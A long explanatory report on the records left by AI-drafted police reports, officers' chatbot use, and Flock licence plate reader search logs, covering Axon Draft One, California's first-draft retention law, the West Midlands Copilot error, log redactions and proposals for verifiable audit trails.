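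Some errors in AI-drafted reports are harmless. The Federation of American Scientists reports that an officer in Utah received a draft in which he turned into a frog, because a film had been playing in the background. Other errors are harder to spot. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave AI tools the facts of an assault, including that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility. The resulting report included the unsupported claim that the victim had refused to go, which a defence lawyer could use to suggest the injuries were minor.

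Axon offers departments several safeguards. By default, Draft One blocks drafts about felonies or incidents that ended in an arrest, though a department can lift either block. The log records the incident details the officer entered, so a supervisor can see whether he was refused a draft for a felony and then relabelled it a misdemeanour. A department can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Another setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. At 10%, an officer must change 40 words of a 400-word draft, and moving words around counts.

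These settings test whether the officer looked at the draft, but an officer can look at a draft and still miss its errors. The Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, which is much harder to catch than a squirrel because it is plausible. This was a university exercise and the officers had no training in editing AI text, so trained officers might do better.

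The signature requirement also has gaps. An officer can copy half the draft, in pieces of up to 250 characters, before the software asks him to sign. When a department creates a new user role, people in that role can read transcripts and use Draft One, but they cannot watch video unless an administrator allows it. An officer could therefore sign a report based on a recording he has no permission to play.

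### What the records requests turned up

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated what records this process left. It obtained police reports, emails, purchasing documents, policies and software settings from departments that used Draft One, and read them alongside Axon's manuals.

At the time, Draft One did not save the first draft (the text the software produces before an officer edits it) or any later versions. In departments that kept their reports in another company's system, the officer pasted the finished text into that system, and the draft was lost when the officer closed the browser tab.

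An Axon product manager said in a recorded panel discussion that the software doesn't save drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and the lawyers who work with them. Axon's guide gives a more defensible reason, which is to stop copies of police reports from accumulating outside the department's own records system. That would justify keeping drafts off Axon's servers, but it doesn't explain why the software couldn't save them in the department's system.

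The audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting. It could not show which sentences the software had written or whether the officer had changed any of them.

Departments also struggled to say which of their reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from a period of about four months, but only because it required a disclosure at the bottom of each one and could search for the words "Draft One". When police in Frederick, Colorado, needed a list, an Axon representative first told them that no filter existed, then exported one from the company's own data. (An administrator there had written to Axon, after a records request, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them".)

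EFF concluded that Axon had designed the product to avoid accountability. The product manager's remark is good evidence that this was true of the missing drafts. The missing list looks more like neglect, because the representative told Frederick that Axon had not expected anyone to need one, and the 2026 guide describes a report that covers a whole department.

### California's first-draft rule

When EFF published its findings, the California Assembly was considering SB 524, which would require police to keep drafts. The governor signed it that autumn, and since January 2026 it has been section 13663 of the California Penal Code.

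Every state and local law enforcement agency in California must now have a policy covering reports written fully or partly by AI. Each such report must name the AI program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that he reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify the person who used the AI, as well as any footage that went into the report.

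The section adds that a draft is not an officer's statement. A lawyer therefore probably can't treat a mistake in the draft as something the officer once said, but she should still be able to ask why he left the mistake in.

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), went considerably further:

| | Bill as introduced, February 2025 | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
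| Drafts | Keep all of them | Keep the first |
| Edits | The program keeps every change | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, who made changes, which video | Who used the AI, which video and audio |
| Disclosure | On every page | On every page or in the text |
| Officer's signature | No requirement | Required |
| Vendor's use of police data | No limits | No selling or sharing, with narrow exceptions |

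According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025), Assembly amendments narrowed the audit trail and introduced the limit to first drafts. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 17. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored it, and the sheriffs of Riverside and San Bernardino counties opposed it.

California's legislature decided not to require police to keep every draft or log every edit, so a department may not have an edit log to give a lawyer who asks for one. Some summaries still describe the February version, which included these requirements. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, mistakenly writes that California requires an audit trail of changes made after the first draft.

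*Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from the office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, quotes Kate Chatfield, who directs the public defenders' association, as saying that everyone in the legal system deserves to know "who wrote the police report". A reader who has the first draft can compare it with the final report, but cannot see who made a change, when, or whether a supervisor asked for it. The section also sets no penalty for losing the draft, so a judge would have to find one elsewhere, as in New Jersey.

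### What Axon saves now

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply in its existing form. Axon then built a retention feature, scheduled for release in December 2025, a few weeks before the law took effect. Departments in other states can use it too.

Draft storage is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies, which is a fair reason in states that don't require departments to keep them. California does require it, so a department there that leaves the setting off breaks the law with its first AI-drafted report.

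When the feature is on, the system keeps the original AI text but none of the officer's later edits. It never stores the officer's typed or spoken notes, although the log shows whether he provided any. The log also records his name and IP address, which recordings he used, the incident type he entered and the wording of the statement he signed.

A second setting deletes each draft along with the recordings behind it. California requires departments to keep the draft for as long as they keep the report. If a department deletes a video after two years and keeps the report for ten, the setting would destroy the draft eight years too early. Axon warns departments about this. A less obvious problem arises in Axon's own records system, where redacting a narrative to seal part of an incident deletes the original draft. A California department that still held the report would then seem to be in breach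 of the retention requirement.

The system logs each deletion, each download of a saved draft and each change to the retention settings. A lawyer could learn from the log that a draft had existed and when someone had switched retention off. But she would depend on the department and its vendor for the log, as with body camera footage. Axon's guide mentions no hash of the saved draft, and the export is a plain text file that anyone could edit.

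Axon also does not explain what happens when an officer rejects one draft, adds details and generates another. The statute defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which seems to mean the rejected draft. That draft could well be more revealing than the second.

### A "threatening gesture"

EFF used the sentence "the subject made a threatening gesture" to show why authorship matters.

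Suppose deputies arrest Paul Whitlock, the innocent man in the invented pharmacy case, at his front door. Their office allows Draft One for arrest reports. One deputy stands so close that his chest camera shows only Whitlock's shirt. On the audio, the deputy shouts "Put your hand down!" and Whitlock says "Yeah, yeah, okay." The signed report reads, "Whitlock made a threatening gesture toward me," and prosecutors add a charge of resisting arrest.

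Draft One cannot have seen a gesture. If the phrase was in the first draft, it came from something in the transcript, from the deputy's notes or from nowhere. If it wasn't, somebody added it later. What Whitlock's lawyer can find out depends on what the office kept:

| Where the phrase came from | Retention off | First draft kept | First draft, notes and edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software inferred it from "Put your hand down!" | Can't tell | Can tell, if the deputy gave no notes | Can tell |
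| The software rewrote a milder note, such as "he waved his hand at me" | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can tell |
| The deputy typed "threatening gesture" in his notes | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can tell |
| The deputy or a supervisor added it while editing | Can't tell | Can tell that someone added it, but not who | Can tell |

The differences matter at trial. If the deputy added the phrase himself, it is his account of what he saw, and a jury can decide whether to believe him. If the software inferred it from a shout, nobody may have seen a threat, as in the second row, where the deputy saw a man wave.

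EFF wrote that keeping the first draft would let lawyers and judges easily see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. That is true only if the officer gave the software no notes. Otherwise the software has already mixed his words with its own before the system saves anything, and the more details he adds, as Axon advises, the harder it is to tell from the first draft who wrote what. The software's suggestions make this harder still. If the software prompted the deputy to say whether Whitlock had made any threatening movements, and he typed "yes", the idea came from the software and he confirmed it.

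The lawyer could ask the deputy under oath, but he may sincerely remember a threat because he read the phrase within minutes of the arrest and reread it before trial. She could also ask an expert to run the recording through Draft One again to see whether "threatening gesture" appears. But the software may have changed since, and a language model can produce different text from the same input. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, ACLU, 2026) points out that the public doesn't know which models Axon uses or what instructions it gives them. The log entries described in the guide don't include a model version either.

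Whitlock would probably fail the bad-faith test from *Youngblood*, because a deputy who used the software as its maker intended has an easy answer.

### Are drafts like discarded notes?

At the panel where the product manager spoke, another Axon executive gave a better argument for discarding drafts. He said that an officer who writes a report on a word processor does not have to save every version.

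The argument against keeping AI first drafts of police reports has considerable merit. Officers answer for the text they sign, and people work out what they mean by revising. A lawyer with every version could make an honest correction look like a lie. If departments keep first drafts, lawyers will read juries the errors that officers caught, even though the review worked as it should. Officers who expect this may edit less so that they have fewer changes to explain.

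EFF replies that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two, the software and the officer. If a colleague who had only heard the audio wrote the first version of Whitlock's arrest report and the deputy corrected it, any defence lawyer would want to see the colleague's version, and nobody would call it the deputy's discarded notes. The product manager's own explanation supports this view, since drafts could cause "disclosure headaches" only if lawyers had a reason to want them.

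Stanley adds that the company that makes the software may have an interest in how an incident is described. Axon makes both Draft One and Tasers, so its software may help write reports about incidents in which an officer fired a Taser. Years ago, the license plate reader company Vigilant recommended in a training slideshow that police leave its equipment out of their reports where they could. Motorola Solutions later bought Vigilant and now sells an AI report writer too. Stanley doubts that any company is slanting its drafts yet. If first drafts were saved, researchers could check them for slant, for example by comparing several hundred drafts about Taser incidents with the videos.

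The word-processor comparison suits the officer's edits much better than the software's text, and California's compromise roughly follows that distinction. The comparison fits the officer's notes less well than it first appears to. They are his own words, but he wrote them as instructions to a machine that then produced evidence, and without them nobody can tell what the machine contributed. Keeping the notes under the same terms as the first draft, including the rule that they are not a formal statement, would add little burden.

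### Prosecutors and other states

Some prosecutors have avoided the problem by rejecting AI-drafted reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any narrative produced with the help of AI. Its memo described an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who swears to a report like that has certified something false, and for years defence lawyers can raise it whenever he testifies.

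The office left open the possibility of accepting AI-drafted reports once they become reliable, but until then it can refuse only the ones it can identify. A department that doesn't label AI-drafted reports, as Lafayette didn't, could submit them by accident. Before California's state law passed, the Santa Clara County District Attorney took a milder approach, suggesting that police disclose the use of Draft One in each report.

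Utah passed the first state law on AI-drafted police reports and California the second. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Utah requires agencies to decide which AI tools their staff may use and for which tasks. Each AI-assisted report must carry a disclaimer about the software's role and the author's certification that he checked it for accuracy. Whitlock's lawyer would learn from the disclaimer that software helped write the report, but she would have no first draft to compare it with.

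Refusing AI-drafted reports protects cases from errors and would be the better policy if officers obeyed it. But some may use a chatbot on their own, without the log that even the 2025 version of Draft One kept.

### Chatbots outside the system

On 3 October 2025, during immigration raids around Chicago, a federal agent's body camera recorded the agent asking ChatGPT to write a narrative for a report. The agent gave it a brief sentence about an encounter and several images. The recording became evidence in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a lawsuit over the use of force against protesters and journalists, and Judge Ellis (2025) mentioned it in a footnote to her November opinion.

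She had found that body camera footage repeatedly undermined agents' use-of-force reports. One agent, for example, described protesters as "becoming increasingly hostile" when the video showed them simply standing there. To the extent that agents used ChatGPT for these reports, she wrote, it further undermined their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". She did not say that footage had contradicted the narrative ChatGPT was asked to write, or identify the report it was for. The footnote therefore supports a suspicion about the reports as a group but does not prove that this one was inaccurate.

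The Seventh Circuit vacated her injunction in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026). The majority called the injunction overbroad and noted that the case had already been dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026).

The only record of the agent's ChatGPT request was 42 seconds of video, captured by accident. If the camera had been off, nobody else would have known about the request. If the agent used a personal account, the agency would have no copy of the question or the answer.

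On 16 October 2025, a safety group run by the city council in Birmingham, England, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and West Midlands Police gave it a written report. The report cited a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but no such match took place.

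The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that the error came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), by the chief inspector of constabulary, reports that another interviewee said the force had found the match with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence.

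In the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs concluded that he had not intentionally misled them, because they had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that officers had not disclosed it to him at first. A query record would have shown on the first day that Copilot had been used.

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later, but other AI output may have influenced the decision. The committee says some of the force's key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the ban, contained information from an AI search. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind.

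The same episode weakens the argument for throwing notes away. The police had based much of their case on an unrecorded video call with Dutch officers. The West Midlands officer on the call took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw away the originals. When the Dutch police later disputed the force's account, Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch officers had said.

California's law might not have caught either episode, even if it had applied. It covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An officer who types a sentence into ChatGPT and uploads some photos arguably provides neither, and a police briefing to a safety group isn't obviously an "official report". The legislature could extend the rule to any AI-written text in a police document, but the rule would still depend on officers admitting they had used a chatbot, unless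 departments provided an approved one that kept its own log.

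## License plate reader search logs

When an officer searches for a car on Flock Safety's network, the software records the time, his name and the reason he gave. His department gets no such record if he asks ChatGPT a question on his own phone. Flock, an Atlanta company, has about 120,000 licence plate readers in the United States and contracts with more than 7,000 organisations, according to The Record. Reviews of its search logs have led to dozens of officers losing their jobs and exposed searches that cities thought they had forbidden. But Flock has since removed information from some of the logs, and entries in some public copies have changed from one day to the next.

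### From a passing car to a row in a log

A Flock camera photographs every car that passes. Software converts the plate to text, identifies the car's make, colour and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, and stores this with the time and place. Officers can search these sightings. The software also sends an alert when a plate is on a hot list, such as the stolen-car entries in NCIC, the FBI's national crime database.

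Each agency decides who else may search its cameras. It can share with named agencies, its whole state, everyone within a certain distance or the whole country, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). Van Pelt, in *AMBER Alert*, describes two search tools. "Lookup" takes a full plate and returns up to 30 days of sightings across a state or the country. "Search" also accepts partial plates, car models and bumper stickers, but covers only agencies that share with each other directly. (Van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked?, a website that is highly critical of the company and collects its logs through public records requests.)

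An officer in Texas can see where a car has been in Washington state. The Washington police who own the cameras receive a log entry for the search.

Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes three kinds of log:

| Log | Searches it covers | Officer's name | Plate searched | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization audit | The agency's own | Yes | Yes | The agency |
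| Network audit | Other agencies' searches of its cameras | Removed December 2025 | Removed December 2025 | The agency |
| Public portal | A cut-down list, if the agency publishes one | No | No | Anyone |

All three record the officer's query but not the results. A defence lawyer can learn that an officer searched for her client's car at 9 p.m., but not which sightings came up on his screen.

Outsiders can request the two internal logs under public records laws, but some cities have not provided them. Sedro-Woolley, Washington, told the university's researchers that it had never run the reports and "therefore no records exist". Five other cities refused to release their network audits, saying that nobody there had reviewed them.

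### What people found in the logs

On 9 May 2025, someone at a Texas sheriff's office searched for a woman's car and entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search appeared in the log of the police in Prosser, Washington, a state that protects abortion. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that the search covered 83,000 cameras and was made by a deputy acting for the woman's abusive partner.

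The Washington researchers also found thousands of searches by the US Border Patrol, including in the logs of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly agreed to share data with the agency. Flock said it had run a pilot programme with federal authorities and had "communicated poorly". The researchers could not tell whether the departments had ticked a box for nationwide sharing without understanding what it did, because the records they received did not show who had changed which setting.

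The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that in 2024 Flock turned on nationwide searching for one of the California city's cameras without the police department's knowledge, and that several federal agencies used it. Flock had kept no records for those months, so it could not determine whether the searches had returned any plates. A separate statewide setting was open on 29 of the city's 30 cameras. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) reports about 600,000 unauthorised searches through that setting over more than a year, and says they went undetected for so long because nobody read the access logs.

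Flock Safety (2026) told California agencies by email that it had disabled nationwide lookup across the state in March 2025 and later blocked new sharing with agencies elsewhere. Some searches bypassed such limits by going through an agency that had access. San Francisco police found 299 improper queries that a regional intelligence centre had run for federal and out-of-state agencies, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*.

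Searches for partners and former partners are the most common serious abuse by individual officers. According to the Institute for Justice, a Georgia police chief tracked his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. A Texas officer faces 100 felony counts for allegedly searching for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. A Louisiana sheriff's office fired a deputy who had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, but only after a reporter asked about the searches.

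The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that such cases show the logs work. The ACLU (2026) replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the arrests could represent 95% of the offenders or 5%.

In April 2026 Flock launched Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual patterns for a supervisor, and firings and arrests for misuse multiplied that summer. Savannah's police department, which fired six employees in August, said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your data away*). The evidence had been in the logs, but few people had looked. Press attention must have helped too, so the rise doesn't measure how well the tool works.

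### Stops after a false alert

A driver whom police stop because of an alert needs different records, since nobody searched for her car. The mistake can happen in several places:

| Case | What went wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood, Arkansas, February 2026 | The camera misread a plate | The photo, next to the text the software produced |
| Plymouth, Minnesota, June 2026 | Somebody entered a stolen plate in NCIC with numbers missing | The NCIC entry and who typed it |
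| Brookfield, Wisconsin, August 2026 | Milwaukee police failed to delete an alert | The alert's history |
| San Diego, reported June 2026 | Police suspected a car that was miles from the crime | The time and place of the sighting |

In Sherwood, an officer ordered a couple out of their car at gunpoint, Carscoops reports. In Plymouth, police surrounded a car reviewer and his wife in a borrowed Range Rover. Police told reporters they had received alerts for its plate on two days, according to FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*. Officers with guns drawn stopped a Wisconsin driver twice in one week over a homicide alert, though she had no link to the homicide (Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*). Los Angeles police have stopped lawful owners because their recovered cars were still on a hot list, according to a department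 report that 404 Media obtained.

*When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury* (2026), by the anti-camera campaign Ban the Cams, reports that in a San Diego case, a man named Parra spent nearly a month in jail for an attempted carjacking. A camera record led police to him because of his car's appearance. The same record showed the car five miles from the scene 23 seconds after the crime, which should have cleared him.

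To contest a stop, a driver would need the photo, the text the software read, its confidence score, and the hot list entry as it was at the time of the stop, since someone may correct the entry later that day. Body camera footage could show whether the officer compared the plates before acting. The search logs contain none of this. Flock's event log, which some agencies can export, records changes to hot lists within Flock, but not mistakes made in NCIC, which is a separate system.

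Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, writes that the software never sends alerts for low-confidence reads and that an officer should confirm every plate by eye. He gives an error rate of fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. That figure leaves out errors nobody reported, and it may leave out the Plymouth and Brookfield cases, where the camera seems to have read the plate correctly. An independent reviewer could measure misreads by comparing a random sample of alerts with their photos.

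### Can anyone check a stated reason?

For years, officers could type anything in the reason field for a search. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

In mid-2025 Flock began blocking searches in some states if the reason contained words about immigration or abortion. The ACLU says officers found that reasons such as "investigation" or "hehehe" would get through. In December 2025 the company added a compulsory menu of offences based on the FBI's crime categories. A typed reason became optional unless officers chose "Other" or their agency required one (Thomas (2025), in *Offense Type Dropdown*). In August 2026 Langley announced that every police search would need a case code by the end of the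 year. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but an administrator must review each of those searches.

The menu makes the logs tidier but may make them less revealing. An officer can lie in either field, but one who sees nothing wrong with his motive will reveal it only in free text. The Texas abortion search became public because somebody typed the real reason. If he had picked an offence from a list, the row in Prosser would have looked like thousands of others. A menu would also have hidden what EFF found in the searches of more than 80 agencies, which had used terms such as "roma" and an anti-Romani slur, often without naming a crime.

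A case number can be checked more thoroughly than a menu choice. A reviewer can check whether the case exists, whether it was open that day, whether the officer was working on it and whether the plate appears in the file. Software could do the first three checks. But EFF points out that an officer can reuse a genuine number for an improper search. If he enters the case number of a burglary he is investigating to track his ex-wife, someone would have to read the file to find that her car is unrelated to the case. According to Kantra (2026), Audit Assistance looks for one plate searched under several case numbers, so an officer could avoid that check by using the same number each time.

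Checking another agency's reasons is much harder, because the police in Prosser cannot open a Texas case file. Van Pelt estimates in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup After Public Records Expose Search Activity* that a town on the nationwide network would have to review about 150,000 outside searches a week. At 30 seconds each, that would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 full-time employees. The town could instead check a random sample and ask the searching agency for the page of the file that mentions the plate. If 1% of searches were improper, a sample of 100 would include at least one improper search about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

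A sample of searches would rarely reveal that one officer had searched for the same plate 400 times. Finding this pattern requires sorting the whole log by officer name and plate, and the network audit has included neither since December 2025.

### Flock removes the names and plates

In late 2025, a few police departments answered public records requests with unredacted logs. Because a nationwide search is recorded in the log of every participating agency, each release exposed searches by thousands of other departments. Van Pelt put the data on his site, where anyone could look up a plate. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that the site had 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches. Flock complained to his web hosts that he was endangering officers.

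On 9 December, Flock vice-president Chris Colwell told customers in an email that network audits would no longer include officers' names, the plates and vehicle details they searched for, or their free-text reasons for searching. He wrote that the change was "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (Van Pelt, 2025) quotes that sentence and shows three redacted log rows. Names and plates were also missing from older entries, including some from 2024.

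What happened to the free text is less clear. A day after Colwell's email, Flock wrote on its website that network audits would include any typed reasons and case numbers. Short reasons such as "INV" remain in the redacted rows.

The safety argument is serious, because a man wanted for murder could have typed in his own plate and learned which police force was looking for him. Officers had also pasted far too much into the logs, including one person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history. Van Pelt says a 157-page report on an active gang murder investigation leaked this way.

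But *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, from Have I Been Flocked?, points out that the same search box could help a woman who suspected that a former partner in the police was following her. She can now ask the police departments that own the cameras, but they can no longer see the names or plates. She can also ask the department that employs him, which still has both in its organization audit.

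Flock removed details from its customers' copies of the search logs as well as the public copies, so a police chief cannot see who searched his own city's cameras. Flock could have protected investigations by redacting only the public copies. The redaction also hides which of Flock's own staff ran searches. Flock-affiliated accounts searched police cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, more than 1,000 times in 2025, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* (2026), and the city's logs do not name the people who ran the searches.

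The change also contradicted Flock's earlier promises. In June 2025 Langley wrote that every search and its reason were "preserved permanently" in the records of each agency whose cameras the search covered. Flock called the audit trail immutable in a post that November.

### Entries that changed overnight

A portal log covers the last 30 days, so two copies downloaded a day apart should share 29 days of identical rows. In March 2026 a reader told van Pelt that the copies did not match over those 29 days.

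Van Pelt's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* compares eight copies of the search log from West Des Moines, Iowa, and three from nearby Johnston. Between one West Des Moines copy and the next, 2.6% to 7.1% of the rows that should have stayed the same disappeared, and an equal number of new rows replaced them. Johnston's rates were similar. No row changed in place. Seventeen West Des Moines rows disappeared and then returned, or appeared and then disappeared, and one from 15 March was in only two of the eight copies.

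These are all the swaps between the West Des Moines copies of 23 and 24 March, with times in UTC:

| Date of search | Time in the first copy | Time in the second copy | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 20:56 | 20:52 | Windsor Heights Fresh Stolen |
| 4 March | 20:37 | 20:26 | invest |
| 4 March | 21:00 | 21:39 | invest |
| 5 March | 07:58 | 07:01 | (blank) |
| 15 March | 05:39 | 05:12 | invest |
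| 19 March | 18:49 | 18:22 | (blank) |
| 19 March | 19:00 | 19:14 | (blank) |

The unique identifiers changed as well. If an auditor phoned on Monday about a search, its number might not exist on Tuesday. Van Pelt gives the example of an officer whose shift ends at 9:30, so that a search at 9:00 looks proper and one at 9:45 looks like misuse.

Van Pelt runs a site that campaigns against Flock and used an AI tool to write the comparison script, but anyone with the files could repeat the comparison. His finding covers portal logs from two agencies, not the fuller logs that police use for audits. He also offers an innocent explanation, that Flock may store the log in several databases, some of which may be unavailable when the system builds the file. Pingoru's *Flock Safety incident* (2026) lists a problem around that time with network audit downloads and portals, which lasted just over a day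 in February.

The swapped rows suggest another innocent explanation. In all seven pairs, the old and new searches fall within the same clock hour, which is unlikely to be chance. The portal may list only one search per officer and reason each hour, and pick it anew each time. That would explain why the totals match and why rows come back, but it would also mean that the public log omits searches every day by design. Seven pairs are too few to prove this, though Flock's engineers could presumably confirm or rule it out quickly. The company does not seem to have responded publicly to the finding, and nobody appears to have published an independent test. Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox to review its products in 2026, but Langley's announcement of the review does not mention the accuracy of the logs.

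Some evidence also suggests gaps in network audits. On 8 August 2025, statewide lookups almost disappeared from the log in Santa Cruz, California, while searches in the portal logs of 81 California agencies held steady. The neighbouring city of Capitola had the same drop. Van Pelt suspects that Flock had mislabelled searches in July and made a mistake when correcting them. The two cities might instead have switched off statewide lookup, although he notes that the number of agencies with access stayed about the same.

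### What a daily tree head would have settled

Suppose that Flock had signed a tree head for the full West Des Moines log every night and sent it to the state auditor. The auditor could then have asked for a consistency proof between the heads of 23 and 24 March, and for inclusion proofs for the two searches in the second row of the table above:

| What happened overnight | Is the old log intact inside the new one? | The 20:37 search, which vanished | The 20:26 search, which appeared |
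|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody swapped one entry for the other | No | Only in the old log | Only in the new log |
| Somebody added a late entry, and the portal dropped another | Yes | In both logs | Only in the new log |
| The portal failed to fetch some entries, or listed a selection | Yes | In both logs | In both logs |

In the first case, Flock could not produce a valid consistency proof, so the auditor would know that somebody had altered the log. In the last case, the proofs would show that the log was sound and the error was in the download. A tree head also contains the number of entries, so if the full log grew by 300 entries in a day and the portal by four, everybody would know that the portal showed only some of the entries.

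Flock could also publish heads for the internal logs, because the heads would hide names and plates. If Flock had also hashed each field separately with a random number, it could have redacted the names in December and still proved that it was only withholding them.

Tree heads could not show whether Flock ever recorded the missing Santa Cruz lookups. To check this, an auditor would compare agencies' logs, since a nationwide search should appear in all of them. Van Pelt tried this for June 2025 in *Secret Searches* and counted 1,907,643 distinct entries. No single agency's log had more than 382,998 of them. The true gap is probably much smaller, because he counts entries as distinct even if they differ by only one letter, and agencies redact the same search in different ways. Giving each search a single permanent identifier would make the comparison easy.

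### Seven days or thirty

By default, Flock used to delete sightings after 30 days. In August 2026 it cut the default to seven days because, it said, over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. Existing customers keep their current retention periods, and agencies can still choose longer ones.

The shorter period improves privacy. A month of sightings can show where somebody sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. An officer who stalks his ex-wife would see one week of her movements instead of four, and a leak would expose less. The ACLU recommends an even shorter period of 48 hours.

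A seven-day retention limit gives a driver little time to get sightings that show where she was. She may not have a lawyer by then, and in a criminal case discovery usually comes much later. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists a driver named Purcell who cleared himself with a receipt from a Wendy's restaurant that placed him elsewhere at the time of the offence. Sightings from other cameras could do the same for drivers without a receipt. Parra was in jail for nearly a month, so under a seven-day rule any sightings of his car on the way to or from that camera would have expired while he was there, unless somebody had saved them.

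Flock's Evidence Mode lets detectives preserve sightings that would otherwise expire during an active investigation. Detectives choose what to save, and they have little reason to save a photo of the suspect's car across town from the crime. If they let it expire, a court applying *Youngblood* would probably consider it only potentially useful evidence and require the defendant to prove bad faith.

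Evidence Mode might also keep too much data. The ACLU quotes Flock as saying that when a search is tied to a case number, "that data is preserved". By the end of the year, nearly every police search will need a case number. If the system preserves everything each search returns, the seven-day limit will protect only people whose cars never come up in a search.

Minnesota has a better rule. State law requires police to delete sightings within 60 days unless they need them for an active investigation, but a criminal defendant can ask them in writing to preserve data that may clear him. With seven-day deletion, that request would nearly always come too late, so the stop itself should trigger preservation. When an officer acts on an alert, the system could automatically save the photo, the reading, the hot list entry and that car's other sightings from the same day, and the officer could give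 the driver a reference number. This would add little surveillance, because it concerns one car and the driver could ask for early deletion.

None of this is a reason to delete the search logs quickly, since they record what the police did. The logs can also be lost when a contract ends. In August 2026 the sheriff's office in Oconee County, South Carolina, asked to cancel its Flock contract days after the county council voted to request the Flock audit logs. The sheriff said he wanted to save money because the council was about to ban the cameras. *South Carolina County Demands Preservation Of Flock Audit Logs* (Wood, 2026) reports that the council feared cancellation would delete the logs and demanded their preservation. County officials held back the cancellation request, and there is no evidence that anyone deleted data.

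### What state laws require

States differ on what a search record must contain and who has to check it:

| State | Required in each search record | Who audits | Limit on keeping sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Time, plate or other search terms, user, purpose | The agency, under its own policy | None for local police |
| Virginia | Time, plate or other search terms, user, purpose | The agency, every month | 21 days |
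| Minnesota | The query, the response and the factual basis for the search | An independent auditor, every two years | 60 days, with exceptions |

Minnesota's requirement to record the response to each search is the most useful to a defendant, because the log then includes what the officer saw. Minnesota's auditors come from outside the agency, but they audit only every two years, so an officer could search for his ex-wife every day for a long time before they noticed. Virginia's monthly audits would catch him sooner if his colleagues did them properly.

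California requires agencies to keep a record with specified contents both when they search plate data and when they give others access to their own. If Flock's redactions replace the user and the plate with asterisks in a California department's network audit, the department arguably does not have the record the law requires, even if Flock or the searching agency does.

Illinois requires police from other states to promise in writing that they will not use its plate data to enforce abortion or immigration laws. According to the Berkeley board, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found in August 2025 that Flock had nevertheless let US Customs and Border Protection search that data. The Washington researchers cite evidence that agencies regularly break the California, Virginia and Illinois laws. Their own state had no law on plate readers when they published in October 2025.

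## Sealed surveillance orders

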